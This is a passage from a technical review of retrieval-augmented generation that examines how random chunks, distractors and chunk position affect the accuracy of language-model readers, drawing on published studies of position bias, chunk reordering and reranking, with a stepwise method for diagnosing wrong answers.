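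Random words produced a much larger average gain, 7.4 points on RGB, but most of it came from one of the eight readers, Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained an average of 2.3 points, or about seven questions out of 300.

Llama 2 13B's starting score looks like another prompt artefact. Even with the gold chunk, the model did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and without retrieval it scored only 17.0%. A model that merely lacked the answer would be unlikely to score that low unless it often chose "Uncertain" or failed to give a usable choice. Its outputs would show which happened.

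Format problems are a less plausible explanation for the smaller gains of Llama 3 and Qwen2, which started at about 86%. Wu and colleagues suggest that beneficial noise leads to better-formatted answers and clearer reasoning. They compared 100 pairs of outputs, with and without noise, from each of seven question sets. On average, the format was better with noise in 26 pairs and without it in 23, while the reasoning was clearer with noise in 37 and without it in 31. These differences are too small to support either explanation. Still, the gains from random words were statistically significant for both readers, so they may be real, but their cause is unknown.

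Wu and colleagues tested web addresses and code by having ChatGPT insert them into text while preserving the answer. This changes how the evidence is written, which could make the answer easier to find, so the result doesn't show that an extra irrelevant chunk helps.

### Random chunks compared with distractors

The better-supported finding in *The Power of Noise* is that distractors harm accuracy more than random chunks do. Under the first revised instruction, 14 random chunks lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. Mazuryk and colleagues didn't test distractors with that instruction, but in Yeh and Li's comparison, described earlier, distractors did about four times as much harm as random documents.

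The contrast is even larger in tests of seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added either a random document or a distractor to questions from three RAG datasets. Random documents lowered every model's score on every dataset, by an average of 7.6 points. Distractors lowered scores by an average of 29.3 points and did more harm than random documents in 19 of the 21 model-dataset pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3 points from random documents but about 50 from distractors on two of the three datasets.

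A language model wrote these distractors for each question, so they may be more misleading than what a retriever usually returns. The pattern also has exceptions. On one dataset, a random document lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 70.0% to 41.0%, while a distractor lowered it only to 63.3%.

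## Where in the prompt does a model use a chunk best?

The harm from distractors also depends on where the gold chunk is placed among them. Models often use a chunk at the start or end of the prompt better than one in the middle. Whether the start or the end works better depends on the model, the surrounding chunks and probably the wording of the prompt. In some experiments, position hardly mattered.

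### Moving one gold chunk through the prompt

Researchers measure positional bias by moving only the gold chunk while keeping the question and the set of chunks the same. Neither missing evidence nor extra noise can then explain a change in accuracy. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration. It used 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The retriever Contriever supplied 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages most similar to the question that contained none of the known answers. The distractors stayed in order from most to least similar while the gold passage moved.

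The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens.

| Reader | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat 13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT 30B | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |

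GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the gold passage moved from first place to tenth, leaving it lower than with no passages at all. Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as a U-shaped curve, but the curve is lopsided for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and LongChat's accuracy barely recovers when the gold passage is last. Accuracy varied by less than five points for MPT and Claude. MPT did slightly better with the gold passage last, and Claude did equally well with it first or last.

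Models might treat the first search result as the best one. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold passage came first and rose slightly when it came elsewhere, but the accuracy curve kept its shape, so this tendency explains little of the effect of position. Position also still mattered when random passages replaced the distractors.

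Later tests found similar curves, with exceptions. *Evaluating Language Model Context Windows* (2024) tested eight long-context models with a fixed set of distractors, and most did worse when the answer was between 25% and 75% of the way through the context. Claude 2.1 had done well with needles planted at the top of a long text, but it did less well with a real document there. In *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023), most open models had trouble with passages near the end as well as in the middle, much like LongChat.

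### Readers with opposite biases

In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested the gold passage in every position in prompts of five and ten passages. They surrounded it with random passages, distractors from a BM25 search, or BM25 results that could also contain the answer. The table shows how scores changed when the gold passage moved from first place to last in five-passage prompts on Natural Questions.

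| Reader | Among distractors | Among random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −12.45% | −1.16% |
| Solar 10.7B | −2.72% | −1.34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +6.81% | +1.95% |

Llama 2 and Solar did better with the gold passage first, and Mixtral did better with it last. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 scored higher with the gold passage in second, third or fourth place than at either end, the reverse of the usual pattern. A fourth reader, TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, showed a strong position bias with every kind of passage.

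For the three larger readers, position had no significant effect among random passages. But in *The Power of Noise*, Llama 2 scored 21 points higher with the gold chunk near the question than far from it, even though the other four chunks were random. Position may matter mainly when several passages resemble the question, because the gold passage is then harder to find, but that can't fully explain the Llama 2 result.

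### Why position might matter

One likely cause is the causal mask, which lets each layer of a language model update a token using only that token and earlier ones. Information from an early chunk can therefore reach the question directly or through any chunk in between, while information from the last chunk can reach it only directly.

In a simple example, a prompt has three chunks, A, B and C, followed by a question. Each of these four items is a single token, and each layer takes an equal average of everything it can use. The table shows how much of the question's final value comes from each item.

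| Model | A | B | C | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

In the second layer, the question's value is the average of the four items' first-layer values. A makes up all of its own first-layer value, half of B's, a third of C's and a quarter of the question's, so A's share of that average is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52.

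Real models also have residual connections, which add a layer's output to a token's old value instead of replacing it. The last row shows the result if each layer keeps half of the old value. The question then retains much more of its own information, which produces a U-shape.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general case. For a long prompt and H layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x is

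(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

where x runs from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. With two or more layers, influence is greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the very last token.

Chowdhury argues that this mechanism causes the lost-in-the-middle effect. But the last token of a RAG prompt belongs to the question or to something after it, not to a chunk. In the toy example too, the question's share rises, while influence falls steadily from A to C. This mechanism alone would therefore favour the first chunk, and a preference for the last chunk needs another explanation.

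Training may explain part of the last chunk's advantage. Chowdhury measured how strongly small changes to each token affected the output of a Qwen2 model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters. Before training, the effect varied with token position in a U-shaped curve that closely matched the theory. After training, the curve was still U-shaped, but the peak at the end had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, enough to reach into the last chunk. Smaller peaks also appeared at the boundaries between documents.

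Position encodings, which give the model information about the order of tokens, can also favour later chunks. Common kinds weaken attention between distant tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how this competes with the causal mask. If attention shrinks by a factor of e^(−m) with each token of distance, the most influential token after t layers is about

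t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens back. With 24 layers, that is 37 tokens for m = 0.5 and 228 tokens for m = 0.1. Stronger decay favours recent text, while more layers favour earlier text. The authors derived a similar but weaker decay for rotary encodings, a popular type. Chowdhury found that removing rotary encodings made no difference in an untrained model, but they could still matter once a model has learned what to attend to.

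In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined the causal mask, residual connections and position encodings in one theory of how information flows. Across 30 pairings of language models and datasets, the average gap between the predicted and measured profiles of token influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory based on attention alone. This is good evidence that a model's design shapes how much influence each position has.

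However, a chunk can strongly influence the answer without making it more accurate, as when a distractor causes a wrong answer. Llama 2 and Mixtral both use causal masks but favoured opposite ends, so the mask can't determine the bias by itself.

### Attention and training data

Models often give a great deal of attention to the first few tokens, called attention sinks, whatever their content. Wu, Wang and colleagues trace these sinks to the causal mask and to softmax, which turns attention scores into weights and never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero. But the first tokens of a RAG prompt usually belong to the instruction, so sinks don't directly explain why a model would favour the first chunk.

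*Found in the Middle* (2024) has more direct evidence, because it measured attention to whole documents. Documents at the start and end got the most attention, however the documents were ordered. When the gold document was tenth and the reader answered wrongly, the answer depended strongly on the first document. Correcting the attention for position helped the reader use documents in the middle and improved its answers, so attention was probably part of the cause of the position effect.

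Attention weights don't always show where a model uses a chunk best. Hutter and colleagues found that when the other passages were random, TinyLlama attended mostly to the gold passage when it answered correctly and to the first passage when it didn't. When the others were distractors, it gave much more attention to the last passage, yet it was still more accurate when the gold passage came first. They caution against treating the attention pattern as the cause of the bias.

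Training data can also create a positional bias. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained tiny networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. Networks with position encodings developed a U-shaped curve when the answer was always first or last in the training examples, but not when it was equally likely to be anywhere. Deeper networks still favoured early items more strongly. The experiment does not show that training data caused the curve in any commercial model.

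Training can apparently remove the bias too. In *Never Lost in the Middle*, a model trained to answer regardless of where the relevant passage appeared found the right passage about 99% of the time at all five positions tested. The test was synthetic, but the result makes it unlikely that a model's design puts a hard limit on how well it can use chunks in the middle of the prompt.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to cause the U-shape. Liu and colleagues found the U-shape in MPT 30B both before and after tuning, though tuning reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4.

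Flan-UL2 processes the prompt without a causal mask. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant chunk when prompts were no longer than those in its training. On longer prompts, accuracy was again U-shaped, with the lowest scores when the chunk was in the middle. The small variation on shorter prompts is consistent with the causal mask contributing to the U-shape, but the results on longer prompts suggest that unfamiliar prompt lengths can also cause it without a mask.

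### Reversing the whole ranking

A working pipeline doesn't know which chunk is gold, so it can only order chunks by an estimate such as similarity. In *U-NIAH*, most-similar-first order usually scored higher than most-similar-last order. The table shows the difference in average judge score, where a positive number means most-similar-first scored higher.

| Source length (tokens) | 3 needles | 7 needles | 15 needles |
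|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16K | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 16K–32K | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 32K–64K | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 64K–128K | 0.69 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

With seven needles, the advantage disappears above 32K tokens, and the slight reversal there is too small to mean much. With fifteen needles, the advantage also nearly disappears in long sources, but with three it doesn't.

Putting the most similar chunks last hurt smaller readers far more than larger ones. It lowered the average score by 16.89% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.75% for Qwen2.5 7B, but by 3.90% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.37% for Qwen2.5 72B. A plain average of these four losses is 8.0%, but the scores behind the table imply a loss of 5.2%, so the two calculations must weight the tests differently.

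Xiong and colleagues suggest that reader models pay most attention to the start of a long prompt, the "prime memory zone". They add that opening with a lot of irrelevant text disrupts how the reader processes what follows, and that most training text doesn't open this way. In contexts under 16K tokens, the reversed order increased the rate of missed needles by about 60%. In longer contexts, it also made small readers more likely to find the right facts but then treat them as doubtful or reject them.

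### Did top-K prompts inflate the difference?

Part of the gap may come from an uneven comparison. Xiong and colleagues may not have run top-K in both orders, although they write in their conclusion that they ran all three methods that way. If they ran top-K just in most-similar-first order, only that order's average includes short prompts with less noise.

The published scores allow a rough correction. Let F be the average for most-similar-first order and T the top-K score. If each combination of method and order had the same number of tests, the most-similar-first average without top-K would be

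(3F − T) / 2

With three needles at 16K to 32K tokens, this is (3 × 9.22 − 9.77) / 2 = 8.95. The most-similar-last score is 8.10, so the gap shrinks from 1.12 points to 0.85. Averaged over all twelve cells of the table, the gap shrinks from 0.43 points to about 0.34.

The correction matters most with three needles, where top-K scored so well: the average gap falls from 0.70 to about 0.39. With seven needles, the gap rises from 0.21 to 0.29 and the reversal above 32K tokens disappears, because top-K's poor scores on those long sources had pulled down the most-similar-first average. The uneven design could therefore have exaggerated the order effect with three needles and understated it with seven, but it is unlikely to have created the whole effect.

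It could also have inflated the small readers' losses. They did worse with the fuller prompts, so using top-K on only one side of the comparison would have helped them most.

The mismatch noted earlier between the mean score by filling method and the mean by order is weak evidence that the design was uneven, with top-K run in one order only. In that case, the two means differ by 0.09 points in a typical cell, compared with 0.14 if top-K ran in both orders and 0.13 if the order averages left out top-K altogether. None of the three fits exactly. A separate score for each combination of method and order would show whether the design was uneven.

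### Why do some studies favour the first chunk and others the last?

In *The Power of Noise*, Llama 2 usually did best with the gold chunk next to the question, whereas *U-NIAH* favours putting the best matches farthest from it. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The *U-NIAH* prompts were often ten times as long, but longer prompts seem to shift the advantage towards the end, not the start. The table shows how many points higher the models tested by Liu and colleagues scored with the gold passage first than with it last.

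| Reader | 10 passages | 20 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (16K) | 14.4 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| LongChat 13B | 13.6 | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 1.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| MPT 30B | 0.5 | −2.6 | −2.5 |

The advantage of being placed first is smaller with 30 passages than with 10 for all four readers. In *U-NIAH*, it also shrinks as the source gets longer when there are seven or fifteen needles. In *The Power of Noise*, Llama 2 did slightly better with the chunk far from the question, but after adding distractors, it did better with the chunk near the question, and by a larger margin. Length may explain the changes within each experiment, but it makes the disagreement between the experiments harder to explain.

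Some of the conflict comes from differences between reader models, as with Mixtral and LongChat, but studies of the same model can also find opposite results. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B favoured the end of the prompt, while the 13B and 70B versions had U-shaped curves. Hutter and colleagues, however, found that the 7B model favoured the start on Natural Questions.

The wording or layout of the prompt could be responsible. Hutter and colleagues describe their prompts as an instruction followed by a "question-context pair", so the question may have come before or after the passages. If it came before, the first passage was nearest the question, and the results of all three experiments with Llama 2 7B would largely suggest that closeness to the question helps.

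The number of gold chunks matters because reversing a ranking moves some chunks farther than others. A single gold chunk at the top of the ranking moves from one end of the prompt to the other. With fifteen needles, some gold chunks rank much lower and stay near the middle in either order. That would weaken the effect of order, especially in long sources, where more distractors can outrank the needles. This explanation fits the shrinking gap in the 15-needle case, but it doesn't explain why the best matches do better at the start.

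Xiong and colleagues favor the explanation that irrelevant text at the start of the prompt confuses the reader, but the evidence for it is mixed. The self-doubt they observed in small readers fits this explanation, since a reader may treat the whole prompt as irrelevant if it starts with thousands of tokens of unrelated text. But in *The Power of Noise*, Llama 2 got its best score when 14 random chunks came before the gold chunk. Those chunks contained only about 1,400 words, so an irrelevant opening may be harmful only when it is long. Researchers could test the explanation by keeping the gold chunks next to the question and the prompt length fixed, and changing only how relevant the opening is.

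## Does reordering help when a real retriever fills the prompt?

Reordering five or ten retrieved chunks has made little difference to accuracy, and no arrangement has reliably beaten a random one. Gains seem larger with dozens or hundreds of chunks, but most of those experiments compared the new order only with putting the most similar chunks first, which may be a weak baseline.

In a working system, the top-ranked chunk may be the evidence or a convincing distractor. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measured how position affects both kinds of chunk, then used real retrievers to fill the prompt.

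### A good position helps distractors too

The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about relatively obscure subjects. Cuconasu and colleagues first placed one relevant passage among weak distractors, using the same cut-offs for "weak" and "hard" as Amiraz and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate with the relevant passage near either end. They then replaced the relevant passage with a hard distractor. With the hard distractor at the start or end of the prompt, Qwen attempted an answer instead of declining in 36% to 44% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% when it was in the middle. Three Llama 3 readers were less sensitive to the position of the relevant passage, but hard distractors generally misled them more at the edges too.

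The next test put both kinds of passage in the same five-passage prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen answered correctly.

| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In third place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In fifth place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

One hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. With the distractor present, the best order scored about 5 points higher than the worst, so reordering could give a useful gain to someone who knew which passage was relevant and which was the distractor. Moving the distractor from third place to last lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when the relevant passage was first or second, but raised it by 0.8 points when the relevant passage was fourth.

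In one example, the researchers asked Qwen when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The second passage mentioned the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City, but a hard distractor in fifth place listed only the country's Summer Games, most recently in Atlanta in 1996. Qwen answered 1996. When the researchers moved the distractor to third place and left the relevant passage in second, Qwen answered 2002.

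### Better retrievers also return stronger distractors

In the realistic test, the retrievers searched 27 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the top results included at least one hard distractor. BGE is an embedding model.

| Retriever | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| BM25 with reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 |
| BGE | 49.8 | 62.8 |
| BGE with reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 |

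The two BGE pipelines were also better at finding relevant passages. The reranker only re-sorted each retriever's first 25 results, so it moved existing distractors up the list rather than finding new ones, presumably because a reranker also gives high scores to passages that resemble an answer.

With BGE and the reranker, 76% of questions in Natural Questions and 45% in TriviaQA had a hard distractor in the top ten results.

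Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy for more than 60% of the test questions. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they scored each passage by showing it to Qwen on its own. A model may ignore a hard distractor when the prompt also contains the answer. In the five-passage test, adding a hard distractor changed overall accuracy by only 5 to 8 points.

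### Five arrangements of the same passages

Cuconasu and colleagues then took 1,500 new questions, 500 from each set, and arranged the retrieved passages in five orders. Three were most similar first, most similar last, and random. The other two were based on the results of the controlled tests.

"MaxRelevance" puts the highest-ranked passages in the positions where a relevant passage had helped most. For Qwen with five passages, the top-ranked passage goes last and the second-ranked one goes first. "MinDistraction" puts those passages where a hard distractor had done the least harm, so the top-ranked passage goes in the middle.

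These are the percentages of correct answers with BGE and the reranker.

| Reader | Passages | Most-similar-first | Most-similar-last | Shuffle | MaxRelevance | MinDistraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 68.53 | 71.33 | 71.00 | 71.73 | 70.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 65.80 | 68.00 | 66.73 | 67.33 | 66.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 69.13 | 69.60 | 69.87 | 69.60 | 69.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 74.33 | 74.40 | 74.60 | 74.33 | 75.47 |
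| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 70.20 | 71.00 | 71.40 | 71.33 | 70.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 64.47 | 66.47 | 65.67 | 65.80 | 65.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 68.47 | 70.80 | 70.07 | 68.80 | 69.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 75.13 | 75.00 | 75.67 | 76.13 | 74.33 |

Cuconasu and colleagues report that none of these results differed significantly from shuffling. They argue that two effects cancel out, because relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so putting top-ranked passages in the best positions favors both. With five passages, Qwen's scores under MaxRelevance and MinDistraction differ by less than a point, even though the two orderings treat the top-ranked passage in opposite ways.

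The controlled results suggest that the cancellation is only partial. Moving the relevant passage from third place to last gained 3.5 points, while moving a hard distractor the same way cost about 2.3. If the top-ranked passage is relevant with probability p and a hard distractor with probability d, moving it from third place to last should change accuracy by roughly

3.5p − 2.3d

points. With invented values of p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, that is a gain of 1.6 points.

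Other factors could shrink the gain further. Many prompts contain several relevant passages, so one of them may be well placed in any order, and other prompts contain none. Some reader models can also answer many of the questions without retrieval. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 72.1% on the same three question sets without any passages, so retrieval added only two or three points, and most of its correct answers probably didn't depend on the order. Cuconasu and colleagues could separate these explanations by reporting results for prompts with exactly one relevant passage, with and without a hard distractor.

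### Could the test have detected a gap of two or three points?

All five arrangements used the same questions, so only questions that one order gets right and another gets wrong affect a comparison. If c is the share of such questions and n the number of questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 √(c / n)

If c is 14%, roughly the highest value compatible with the order scores Cao and colleagues reported for other readers, the margin with 1,500 questions is 1.9 points. The test would then usually have detected a real gap of three points but missed a gap of two points almost half the time.

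Qwen's best score with five passages, 71.73%, is 0.73 points above shuffling, well within the margin. But most-similar-first order scored 2.47 points below shuffling. That gap would be significant unless the two orders gave different results on more than 24% of the questions, which seems high. According to the appendix, the significance test for ten passages compared the best arrangement with shuffling. If the test for five passages did the same, it did not cover the largest gap in the row.

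Cuconasu and colleagues also don't report a test of the two similarity orders against each other. They published results for 15 combinations of reader, retriever and number of passages. Most-similar-last order scored higher in 13 of them and 0.13 points lower in each of the other two, and its average lead across all 15 was 0.9 points. The combinations share questions, so they are not 15 independent results, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that most-similar-first order is slightly worse in short prompts. Most-similar-first order also scored an average of 0.7 points below shuffling. In *U-NIAH*, most-similar-first order did better than most-similar-last, though mostly in much longer prompts.

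One comparison showed a significant gain from careful ordering. With ten passages from BGE and no reranker, Qwen scored 71.00% with MaxRelevance and 68.87% with shuffling. Among dozens of comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) repeatedly drew subsets of questions of different sizes and found that small subsets can hide or exaggerate the effect of order. By the formula above, 50 questions would give a margin of about 10 points. They also used the subsets to work out how many questions give stable trends while keeping the experiments manageable.

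Gabín and colleagues also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its limited range of questions and its reliance on judge models. When a retriever supplied the documents, the effects of order and context size depended strongly on retrieval quality and the reader model, so an order that works in one pipeline may fail in another.

### Putting the best chunks at both ends

The lost-in-the-middle effect suggests an obvious remedy: put the best chunks at the start and end of the prompt and the worst in the middle. Jin and colleagues tested this with a simple rule. With k passages, the one ranked i-th goes to position

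(i + 1) / 2 if i is odd, and k + 1 − i / 2 if i is even.

With five passages, the order becomes first, third, fifth, fourth, second. In the Corvane Bridge example, this would put chunk A, which contains the opening date, at the top and chunk C, which contains the designer, just below it. Chunk B, which contains the wrong designer and the wrong year, would go next to the question.

Jin and colleagues compared the rule with most-similar-first order on Natural Questions and PopQA, using e5 and BM25 as retrievers. The readers were Gemma 2 9B, with up to 40 passages, and Mistral Nemo 12B, with up to 200. Reordering made a negligible difference with few passages but consistently improved accuracy with many. They published the gains only as curves. For Gemma with e5 on Natural Questions, accuracy stays between about 0.52 and 0.545 with both orders, so the gain was at most two or three points.

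This doesn't contradict Cuconasu and colleagues, who tested only five and ten passages. A longer list has a larger middle where a reader can overlook evidence. Its lower ranks also contain fewer hard distractors, so moving those passages to the middle carries less risk.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the gain requires this rule. The rule puts the second-ranked passage next to the question, but most-similar-last order puts it only one place further away. Shuffling might also have recovered some of the gain. Testing all four orders with 40 or more passages would show whether putting the top-ranked passages at both ends has an advantage of its own.

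### Keeping chunks in document order

Another approach puts the retrieved chunks back in the order in which they appear in the source, regardless of their ranking. Yu and colleagues called this order-preserving RAG, or OP-RAG. On questions about novels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the reader and 128 chunks of 128 tokens each, it scored 44.43 F1, compared with 38.40 when the same number of chunks were ordered from most to least similar. With only a few chunks, the two orders performed about equally well. The same reader scored 34.32 without retrieval, when it received up to 128,000 tokens of the text.

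The baseline again put the most similar chunks first. A gain of six points is large for a change of order alone, but novels are a favourable case because events follow one another and a pronoun in one chunk may refer to someone named in the chunk before. Chunks from unrelated web pages have no shared order.

Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, compared a similar method, DOS RAG, with two multi-stage pipelines, ReadAgent and RAPTOR. They found that well-tuned single-stage retrieval can match elaborate pipelines when both get the same number of tokens. Retrieval can therefore work well with chunks in document order, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order because the pipelines differ from DOS RAG in many other ways.

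Banerjee and colleagues also tried restoring some document structure. They asked questions about research papers, each identified by an author's name or a few words of its title, and gave the reader the top three paragraphs. One version listed the paragraphs by rank. Another placed them in an outline of their papers, with titles and abstracts, and marked the gaps between them. On 38 answerable questions, the outline raised the average judge score for four of five readers, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered it by 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the gain may come from the titles, which help the reader identify the right paper.

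In another test, they gave reader models either the lines of a book most similar to the question, in ranked order, or a continuous stretch of text of about the same length. Both versions contained the evidence. GPT-4.1 scored 9 to 34 points higher with continuous text at all five lengths. GPT-4o scored higher with ranked lines at four of the five, by up to 31 points. GPT-5's scores on the two versions never differed by more than 6 points. The two versions contained different irrelevant text, so order may not explain the differences. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had opposite results, so one presentation is unlikely to suit every model.

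### Reranking the same chunks

A reranker can change which chunks the model receives as well as their order. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) suggests that the choice of chunks usually matters more than their order. The study tested a reranker on questions about long conversations, with 30 candidate pieces of text per question. On the LoCoMo benchmark, reranking raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the system kept 3 pieces, but by only 1.5 points when it kept up to 20. On LongMemEval, the gains were 9.1 and 1.1 points.

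With room for twenty chunks, a plain similarity search already included most of the evidence, so the reranker could add little. It still reordered the chunks and dropped some low-scoring ones, which together gained little more than a point.

Banerjee and colleagues isolated the effect of order by giving each reader the same chunks twice, sorted once by embedding similarity and once by a reranker. They reused the planted facts from their retrieval tests, with 176 to 920 short chunks per prompt. Four readers each answered eight questions at five prompt sizes, which gives 20 comparisons. Reranked order scored higher in 15, the same in three and lower in two.

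| Reader | Similarity order (average %) | Reranked order (average %) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.5 | 87.5 |

Across all the tests, reranking raised the number of correct answers from 114 to 137 out of 160, a gain of 14 percentage points. This is the largest effect of order in these experiments with ranked chunks, but the sample is tiny. All 20 comparisons use the same eight questions, an easier and a harder one for each of four planted facts, so one answer changes a single comparison by 12.5 points. Four facts are too few to tell how large the gain would be for other questions.

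The conditions also favoured reranking. Similarity search had ranked some of the evidence hundreds of places down, and the reranker moved it much closer to the top. Most of the other chunks were ordinary sentences from books, so the reranker probably had few hard distractors to promote along with the evidence. In Cuconasu and colleagues' Wikipedia search, the reranker promoted both the evidence and hard distractors.

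A reranker also adds new information about which chunks are relevant, whereas reversing a list or moving its top-ranked chunks to both ends uses only the retriever's original ranking. The result therefore supports ranking chunks better before putting them in a long prompt, but it does not support any particular rule for rearranging a poorly ranked list.

### Choosing an order for each reader

If the best order differs between readers, a ranker could learn which order works best for each. In *Rank4Gen*, Fan, Chu and colleagues (2026) first gave several readers the same relevant documents in every possible order. Answer quality varied substantially with the order, and an order that worked well for one reader could work badly for another.

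Learning these preferences by trying every option would be very expensive. From n candidates, the number of ways to choose some documents and put them in order is

Σₖ₌₁ⁿ n! / (n − k)!

There are 325 ways to select and order documents from five candidates, and 109,600 from eight. Testing each one would require the reader to generate an answer and a judge to grade it. Fan and colleagues reduced the number to at most 18 mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents per question, plus the orderings of the relevant documents alone. They did this by grouping similar documents, sampling irrelevant ones from different groups and applying six fixed layouts, such as putting the relevant documents at both ends.

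They did this for 141,000 English and Chinese questions and seven readers. A judge model compared the answers, which produced about 990,000 pairs of a better and a worse arrangement. They used about 13,000 of the questions to train a ranker, Rank4Gen, in two stages. It first learned to pick out relevant documents. It then learned to favour the better arrangement in each pair, given a short description of the reader it was ranking for.

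On five benchmarks, Rank4Gen improved answers for most of the readers, by at most 2.08 F1 points for any one reader over the strongest rival method that also selects a set of documents. The gain from order alone could be smaller, because Rank4Gen chooses the documents as well as their order. Shuffling its selected documents and running the readers again would measure the effect of order.

The evidence that each reader needs its own order is also weaker than it looks. Fan and colleagues scored each layout by how often its arrangements were the better rather than the worse of a pair. The largest differences were between readers, with a gap of about 0.5 between Qwen3 8B and a small DeepSeek model. But a reader that answers more questions correctly can score higher on every layout without preferring any of them. Differences between layouts matter more for choosing an order, and they call these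 secondary.

Training the reader to ignore position, as in *Never Lost in the Middle*, avoids the need to find a good order. Jin and colleagues instead trained three readers on prompts with retrieved passages, including noisy ones. On question sets not used in training, accuracy generally changed less as the number of passages grew. Accuracy rose further when they trained readers to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering. They didn't vary the order in these tests, but a reader that better distinguishes evidence from distractors should lose less accuracy when a distractor is in the better position.

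## How can a wrong answer be traced to its source?

A developer can trace a wrong answer by changing one part of the prompt at a time and rerunning the model to see whether the answer becomes correct. These reruns can distinguish between missing evidence, misleading chunks, badly placed chunks and errors in how the model uses the text. Many published schemes instead label errors from logs. This takes less work, but the result depends on which cause the labeler checks first.

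### Changing one thing at a time

The procedure needs questions with known gold chunks, so it works better on a test set than on live traffic. The developer should first rerun the original prompt a few times. If the reader's output varies between runs, some wrong answers will become correct by chance, so a change counts as a fix only if it corrects wrong answers more often than rerunning does.

| Check | What stays the same | What it isolates |
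|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the retrieved chunks with the gold chunks | Everything | Whether the prompt lacked evidence |
| 2. Answer from the gold chunks alone | Question, instruction, reader | Whether the reader can use the evidence when nothing competes with it |
| 3. Put the missing gold chunks in place of the lowest-ranked noise | Length and most of the text | The effect of the missing evidence |
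| 4. Swap distractors for low-ranked chunks | Evidence, length, order | The effect of text that resembles the question |
| 5. Reorder the same chunks | All of the text | The effect of position |
| 6. Ask without documents | Question and reader | What the reader already knows |

The second check removes distractors, shortens the prompt and brings the evidence closer to the question at the same time, so a correct answer shows that the surrounding chunks caused the failure, but not how. The fourth check (the matched control that Repantis and colleagues used) and the fifth narrow down the possible reasons.

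Suppose the reader gets all five Corvane Bridge chunks and names Ruth Keane as the designer. Both gold chunks are in the prompt, so retrieval worked. If the reader names Tomas Vail when given only those two, it can read them correctly. If it also names Vail when a low-ranked chunk replaces the one about Keane's tunnel, the tunnel chunk caused the error. But moving Vail's chunk next to the question might also fix the answer, in which case neither the tunnel chunk nor the chunk order is the only cause.

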